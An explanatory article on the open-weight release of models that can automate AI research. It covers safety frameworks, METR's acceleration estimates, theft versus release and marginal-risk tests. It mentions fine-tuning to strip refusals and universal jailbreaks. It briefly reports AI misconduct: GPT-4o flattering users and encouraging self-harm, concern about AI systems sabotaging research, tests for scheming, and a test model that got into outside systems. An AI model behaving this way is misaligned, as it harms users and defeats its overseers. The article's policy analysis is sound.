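# Open-Weight Release of Models Able to Automate AI Research

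## Open weights, automated AI research and the decision to release

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's products or paid interface. By late 2026 the strongest closed models were doing a growing share of the work of building new models, and developers must now decide whether to publish the weights of models with that ability. Anyone who downloads such a model can use it to help make better AI, and the developer cannot take it back.

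### What a holder of the weights can do

Companies often call their downloadable models open source, but most of these models don't fully meet the traditional definition. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that open source traditionally means public code, data and methods as well, so that others can rebuild the product from scratch. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. The omission matters little for questions of control, because the weights are the result of the expensive part of the work, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run and change the model.

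Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model in private, copy it and share the copies. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples to change its behaviour. A company might do this to teach a model the vocabulary of its trade. Other people do it to remove refusals, the trained habit of declining dangerous requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can only make removing them laborious. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident. The holder can also build an agent by placing the model inside software that lets it run commands, read the results and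 continue working for hours.

A licence can forbid some of this, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited military use.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw a faulty version from everyone using it, as two OpenAI models illustrate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. The company later published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If someone finds a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and the faulty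 copies will keep working.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how others use it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. This kind of screening runs outside the model, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

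Closed models are vulnerable too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch those models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts them with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Z.ai can add filters to the service it hosts, but not to copies on other people's machines.

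### The work of AI research, and how much of it AI does

AI research automation is the use of AI to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. This work includes writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Progress has been uneven across these tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed public account of this progress.

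Coding is the most automated part of AI research. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores quality. When the company polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated the gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic suspected that even this was somewhat high.

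Anthropic tests how well each new model can run experiments toward a fixed goal by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code faster without breaking it. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026.

There is less evidence on how well models interpret results and decide what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether the AI or the human proposed the better next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic selected moments at which the human had erred, the result shows that models improved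 but is weak evidence of whether they beat researchers in general.

Humans keep their clearest lead in choosing ideas, though that lead is narrowing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

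Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The figure is therefore Anthropic's estimate of its own work, based on its own model's grades.

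### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's more concrete statement that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

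The public part of the case relies on an internal Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Unreleased models affect the result; someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

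METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited that change to AI assistance, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models did not speed up like this until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time gain a year later. The lower figure of 1.4 across all developers fits this reading, and METR agrees that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause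 are not public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

If METR is right about the cause, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose they had been contributing equally. To double the total through algorithms alone, algorithmic progress would have to triple, since 1 + 1 has to become 3 + 1. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing research ideas.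 If the two matter equally, then in the simplest model

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

and with experiment compute on its old path, a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

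METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Why research ability is unlike help with weapons

AI research harms nobody directly, unlike the biological weapons work that developers test models for. A misuse team would have no reason to flag someone who used a model to cut the cost of a training run by a fifth. The concern is that better training methods can raise every ability of the next model, including hacking and biology as well as medicine and programming. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Whether the loop can keep accelerating without more computing power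 is an open question. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out only the strongest claims that compute will hold it back.

The ability to automate AI research is also hard to separate from a model's other skills. Developers can filter biology out of the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous topics. They consider it unsettled whether filtering works for skills closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer networks. AI research looks even harder to filter out, because it consists largely of programming, statistics and diagnosing failed runs, which customers want from a coding model. Training the model to refuse would not help much either, since a request to speed up a training script looks the same whether it comes from a student, a hospital or a rival laboratory.

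There is also no obvious point at which ordinary programming skill turns into something that needs special precautions. Anthropic's policy sets the line at "dramatically accelerated" progress. In Cotra's summary, the company meets that condition when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. The condition describes a company, with its staff and computers, more than a set of weights, and the same model could produce a much smaller acceleration elsewhere. Even for Anthropic the line is hard to place. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic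 wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the condition, based on what it expected from future models.

### Access, theft and release

A model's research ability can spread beyond its developer in three ways. Under paid access, customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can log the requests, refuse some and close accounts, though customers can still save the answers and train their own models on them. In weight theft, an outsider or insider copies a closed model's weights without permission. The thief can then do everything described above for a holder of weights, but has good reason to keep the copy secret, and everyone else still has to go through the developer. An open-weight release gives the same abilities to anyone who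 wants them, including universities, small companies, safety researchers, competitors and hostile governments.

Hosted access, theft and open release call for different precautions. Screening requests does nothing against someone who steals the weights, and securing servers doesn't help if the developer publishes them. A developer releasing a model has to take nearly all of its precautions before the release.

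### The question

People disagree about whether and when a developer should publish the weights of a model that can do a substantial part of AI research. Some equate publishing weights with having them stolen, and conclude that a model that needs protection from theft should stay closed. Others would allow a release as long as the model does not advance the open-weight frontier, the strongest capability already available from public weights. Advocates of wide sharing see more danger in leaving automated research to a handful of companies, and want universities, smaller firms and other countries to have it too. Supporters of staged access would start with vetted users and add more as evidence of safety accumulates, publishing the weights last, if at all. Still others argue that the choice stops mattering once other developers have the same capability, which may not take long if open models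 continue to trail closed ones by only months.

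## The view that releasing weights is equivalent to having them stolen

The most restrictive position starts from what developers already say about theft. Several have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which precautions. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger precautions become due. Once a model can automate enough AI research, one of those precautions is to stop outsiders from copying its weights. From there the argument takes four steps:

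1. Above a research-automation threshold, a developer should protect its weights from thieves.
2. The reason is that anyone who held the weights could speed up AI research without the developer's safeguards.
3. An open-weight release gives the same weights to everyone, including anyone who might have stolen them.
4. A developer that has to guard a model therefore must not publish it.

The argument uses the developer's own estimate of the danger, so it doesn't require a new one. This is its main appeal, but it also means the conclusion can't be more reliable than the frameworks it is based on.

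Customers of a hosted model can already use it for AI research. But someone who holds the weights can also build a stronger model from it and run research agents without outside monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Anyone who downloads a capable model and builds on it makes those choices too, and the original developer has no say in them.

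### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets its threshold at models that can fully take over the work of large, first-rate research teams or "dramatically accelerate" it. The threshold covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

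One way to meet the threshold is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is the doubling in the pace of progress described earlier. In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of gains, or about 81-fold (9 × 9). In July the company added that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway improvement, and Anthropic admits that it has been hard to define.

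Anthropic worries about automated AI research because it could make every other threat in the policy, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, arrive very quickly. It recommends that any developer past the threshold make a strong argument that using its products or stealing its weights would not make any user or team, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this probably requires security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers.

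In its recommendation, Anthropic writes that developers who accept a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This suggests that Anthropic worries less about competitors catching up than about the weights reaching people who take no precautions. That supports the equivalence argument, because an open release would give the weights to all such people at once.

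The policy contains nothing about publishing weights. It rules out release only by implication, and the implication is fairly weak, because the security standard is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." At this threshold, the company itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish reports that outsiders review. A developer could do most of this and still publish a model.

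The implication was stronger under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed the company to deploy or store a model past a threshold only if it had the required safeguards in place. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would judge its security by whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights, a standard that no model with published weights could meet. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

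Anthropic's older reasoning also raises a difficulty for the second step. In 2025 the company had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. That May it wrote that the dangers at this level came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and generally did not depend on weight theft. A stolen or published copy can't sabotage Anthropic from within, but it could sabotage any other organisation that used it as a researcher, and few of those would have Anthropic's monitoring. So there is a case against releasing models at this lower level, but it doesn't come from the danger of theft.

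### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for research automation. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can carry out AI research without people. The evidence would be either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI tracks this category because such models could create new problems for human control.

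At the High level of self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires stronger security. For the other two categories, it also requires safeguards against misuse when OpenAI deploys a model externally, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text. A developer that published the weights of a High self-improvement model would therefore give up the main precaution the framework attaches to it.

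OpenAI has applied the framework to a release. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can neither add protections to an open model nor revoke access to it. OpenAI published the models after finding that the larger one, as released, fell below High in all three categories, and after running further tests on biology and hacking. It did not say that it would never publish a model that reached High, but if staying below High is part of the justification for a release, publishing such a model would need a different justification.

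In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks and published a separate governance document for legal purposes. By August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, has two thresholds for AI research. A model meets the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It meets the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security at the higher threshold because unrestricted access to such a model could help a hostile group build still more powerful ones, which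 is close to the second step of the argument. A free download also gives unrestricted access, but Google DeepMind uses this reasoning to support security and does not explicitly extend it to release.

### Anthropic's November determination

In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it did not say that any particular model had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of Anthropic's securities filing with the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it did not think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. In the filing, Anthropic did not indicate which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected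 or when.

Read literally, then, the equivalence argument would rule out Anthropic publishing those future models but not Mythos 5.2. That distinction seems too sharp, because Anthropic expects to build its future models partly with the help of present ones. A well-equipped rival with the weights of Mythos 5.2 would have much of what Anthropic is using to build those future models. Someone who takes the second step seriously should want to keep Mythos 5.2 closed as well.

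The question is hypothetical for Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). It matters in practice for any developer that might publish a model of similar ability, but the threshold is poorly suited to that decision. It describes a company more than a model, so a small developer could build an equally capable model without meeting it. Before a release, it would be more useful to estimate how much the model could speed up the best-equipped recipient's research. None of the three companies' thresholds measures this, because each company wrote its threshold about its own research.

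A rule that forbids publication once acceleration reaches 2 times would also require more precise measurement than anyone can manage. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

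### How theft and release differ

The third step treats an open release as equivalent to a theft by many more people. In practice the two differ in several ways, most of which make release more effective than theft at spreading a capability.

| | Weight theft | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | The thief, plus anyone the thief sells or leaks a copy to | Anyone who downloads a copy |
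| Secrecy | The thief hides the copy, and the developer may not know it exists | Everyone knows that the model is available and can examine it |
| Documentation | Whatever the thief managed to take with the weights | Instructions, supporting software and test results |
| Hosting | The thief's own hardware, or rented machines used covertly | Own hardware, or any company that offers the model as a service |
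| Licence | None, so open commercial use invites a lawsuit | Legal permission, sometimes with conditions |
| Balance between rivals | One rival catches up with the developer | Every rival gains, but by different amounts |

A developer that releases weights can also publish documentation and software that help people use them. The gpt-oss models use a special format for conversations, and OpenAI warns that they perform at their best only if users follow it. For example, the user's software should remove the model's earlier reasoning before continuing a conversation. OpenAI published a guide to the format, and sample software that lets the models search the web and run code. It also compressed the larger model to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A thief who copied only the weights would have to work much of this out alone. An insider who took the weights might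 already know it, so users of an open release have the largest advantage over an outside hacker.

The licence matters most to organisations that obey the law. A university or a listed company would not knowingly build its research on stolen weights, but it can use gpt-oss, which OpenAI published under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. A release therefore gives the weights to many organisations that would not have benefited from a theft. Most of them mean no harm, which is a point in favour of release, but they would also contribute to any general speed-up of AI research.

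Theft is clearly worse than release in only one respect, its secrecy. After a release, governments and security researchers can study the same model that a hostile group is using, but the developer can't warn anyone about a theft it hasn't detected. Secrecy also limits the thief, because someone who wants to keep a copy hidden can't recruit thousands of outside programmers to improve it or sell it openly as a service.

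### Which rivals gain

A more serious objection concerns the balance of power between rivals. If one government or company steals the weights, it catches up with the developer while everyone else stays behind, whereas a release lets all of them catch up at once. Someone whose main fear is that a single rival will gain a hidden lead might therefore think a release is less dangerous than a theft, and so not equivalent to it. Anthropic lists rapid disruption of the global balance of power among its reasons for the threshold, so the objection concerns one of the dangers the policy is meant to address.

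The usual reply is that everyone may receive the same weights, but not everyone can make the same use of them. Suppose two companies employ equally many researchers, and one has ten times as much computing power as the other. In Cotra's simple model, progress grows with the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute, so the richer company advances about 3.2 times as fast (√10). Now give both companies a model that can do the researchers' work. Each can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the richer company has ten times the labour as well as ten times the experiment compute. It now advances ten times as fast:

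√(10 × 10) = 10

In this example the release helps both companies but triples the gap between them. Real research won't follow the formula so neatly, but the direction seems right whenever AI labour replaces human labour, because computing power then determines how much labour a company has. The company that gains most from a release is likely to be a rival with plenty of chips and a weaker model. That may well be the rival that would have gained most from a theft, and a release spares it the trouble and risk of stealing the weights.

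The objection still has some force. A thief improves its position relative to both the developer and every other follower, while a release gives the other followers at least something. But this favours publication only if the developer can't prevent theft, because keeping the weights private is better than either outcome. Anthropic does not seem sure that it can prevent theft, since its plans include projects to reach "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". If theft by a leading state were close to certain, publishing would do less additional harm, but it would still give the weights to all the groups that could never have stolen them.

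### Why guarding a model may not mean keeping it closed

The fourth step also has a gap. Deciding to prevent theft requires almost no weighing of benefits, because hardly anyone loses anything worthwhile when a theft fails. But withholding the weights deprives safety researchers, small companies and everyone else who would have used the model. A danger large enough to justify securing the weights may therefore be too small to justify withholding them. Companies also guard their weights simply because they are worth a great deal of money, so a well-guarded model isn't necessarily dangerous.

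How much this matters depends on how a framework treats benefits. Anthropic's recommended standard for models past the threshold leaves them out and covers only the risk of catastrophe, whether from users, thieves, insiders or the AI models themselves. But Anthropic must also explain in its regular risk reports whether the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". If a model failed the standard, a developer following it could not publish the model whatever the benefits, but a developer that instead weighed risks against benefits, as in the risk reports, might be able to if the benefits were large enough.

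Amodei does not take the fourth step as a general rule. According to The Next Web, he has long argued that a developer loses control of a frontier model as soon as it publishes the weights. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that asked the US government to leave open weights unrestricted. Anthropic did not sign it, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban. In a statement for Anthropic, he called for rigorous testing before release. He doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. As an example, he said a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence might take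 years.

Requiring rigorous testing differs from treating release as equivalent to theft, because a developer can still publish a model that passes. The two policies have the same result only for models that fail. It is also fairly clear what counts as failing a test for biological weapons, whereas for AI research the developer would first have to decide how much acceleration is too much.

OpenAI's position is also mixed. It signed the letter, but in the same month Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Closed-model companies stand to benefit from that scrutiny, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have objected to it. Masnick thinks Anthropic's conditions would remove everything that makes open models good. A commercial motive is a reason to check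 the first step of the equivalence argument, which relies on the developer's untested judgement of danger, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Irreversibility

A developer that discovers a theft can't retrieve the copy, but it can limit the damage somewhat by warning governments, suing anyone who openly uses the model or persuading cloud companies not to host it. It has no such options after a release, because the people with copies have done nothing wrong. They will also still have those copies when new methods make it possible to get better performance from the model.

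Open-weight models have gained new abilities after release before. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was then one of the most capable open-weight models but not a reasoning model. By February 2025 researchers had shown that about a thousand worked examples were enough to turn an existing open-weight model into a reasoning model. Anyone who had kept a copy of Llama could then try the same method on it at little cost. Testers could hardly have measured the resulting ability in July 2024, because the public method for producing it did not yet exist.

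Research automation seems especially open to this kind of late discovery. How well a model does research depends partly on the software around it, which determines how it divides up a problem, remembers earlier results and checks its work. People improve that software constantly, and improvements made for one model often work for another. A pre-release test measures what a model can do with current methods, but the release decision should depend on what it will be able to do with the best methods anyone finds while the copies are still worth using. If later tests show that the first estimate was too low, a developer can tighten access only if it has kept the weights.

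Anthropic's record suggests that late discovery is likely. In February 2026 it wrote that the entry-level research threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that it had to rely on more subjective judgements than it would like. In the first version of its securities filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, as Zinner points out, it added that this had already occurred. With a closed model, a mistake like that means some months of weaker precautions than the developer intended, but a developer that had published the model during those months could not correct the mistake at all.

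So a developer near a threshold has good reason to wait, since it can release the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Waiting has drawbacks too, and a given set of weights doesn't stay dangerous forever. A model that could accelerate AI research in 2026 may add little in 2028, when everyone has better ones. Its holders would keep whatever they had discovered in the meantime, but the old weights would no longer give a thief or a downloader much of an advantage.

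Anthropic's standard allows for this, because it depends on whether stolen weights would make anyone "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If models of the same strength were already free to download, stealing one more would make little difference. The developer would then have less reason to guard its weights and, if release is equivalent to theft, less reason to withhold them.

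## The view that a model may be released if it does not advance the open-weight frontier

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta have each justified a release partly by pointing out that models of similar strength were already free to download. Their rule, the frontier criterion, is roughly that a developer may publish a new model if it does no better than the best available open-weight models, or only slightly better, on the same tests of dangerous ability. For these tests, the developer removes the new model's safeguards and draws out as much of that ability as it can through extra training, better tools and repeated attempts.

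Supporters of this rule argue that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download equally capable ones. A new release gives someone who wants to misuse an open model another option but hardly any new ability. Withholding it hurts people who would have put it to good use, perhaps because it runs on cheaper hardware or has a better licence. Even someone who thinks the existing open models are unsafe and should never have been released can accept that another of the same strength does little further harm.

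The rule is also practical. Within a few weeks, a company can compare its model's test scores with those of existing open-weight models, while nobody can say with much confidence how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

### Marginal risk

The criterion descends from the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the idea to a policy brief that advised comparing open models with closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed it into a six-step analysis:

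1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop had made such images possible for years, because open image models made them much easier for people without skill to produce.

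The frontier criterion draws mainly on the fourth step of this analysis and compares a model only with the best open-weight models. This is a stricter test than comparing it with closed models, which are usually more capable. It is also more cautious, because a closed model's developer can monitor users, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The requirement to test a modified version of the model comes separately from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which had already argued that an assessment must consider how easily others could remove the safeguards and share the modified model.

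Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their method was not a complete framework for release decisions, because it has no way of weighing a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They considered deliberate misuse and left out scenarios in which AI systems take over. Automated AI research falls largely outside the problems they considered.

### OpenAI's comparison in biology

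In August 2025 OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the model further to see how dangerous others could make it, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. They then compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

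| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Comparable to Kimi K2 | Above 63%, the 80th-percentile expert score, but below 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers |
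| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Below the median expert score of 42% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Clearly better than the others | Below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert score |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

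Wallace and colleagues used prompts designed to get around the Chinese models' refusals, but did not adversarially fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. An attacker could have improved them as well, so the true gap was probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the conclusion.

The result on unpublished protocols is harder to dismiss. Debugging protocols was where gpt-oss had trailed human experts most in early experiments, and also where it most clearly led other open models. If an attacker's main obstacle is an experiment that keeps failing, a gain here matters more than matching other models on written knowledge. OpenAI noted that no single open model was consistently ahead in biology, so the "frontier" was a set of different scores. Whether gpt-oss advanced it depends on whether one looks at the average or at the skill most likely to hold an attacker back.

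The answer also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Had OpenAI finished before those two releases, the same scores would have looked more like an advance. Supporters can fairly reply that the additional danger had fallen because the other models were available. But a developer whose model fails the comparison can then wait for someone less cautious to publish first.

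### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision. Since Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether releasing the model's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

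Thinking Machines ran its own tests on weapons-related knowledge, hacking and other misuse. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge and hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, and found them comparable to existing open models on weapons and hacking tasks. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by also training it to be better at biology and hacking.

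Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) makes the overall conclusion plausible. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software engineering, Inkling scored 54.3% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But the post and the model card give the company's conclusions on biological weapons and hacking without the scores behind them, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the company would have accepted.

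Thinking Machines itself called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous-capability frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. Such features can give more people access to a dangerous ability even when the model scores no higher than its rivals.

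### What a comparison for AI research would measure

Neither company compared its model with other open models on research automation. OpenAI ran self-improvement tests on gpt-oss but compared the results only with those of its own closed models. Thinking Machines compared coding scores, which cover part of research automation.

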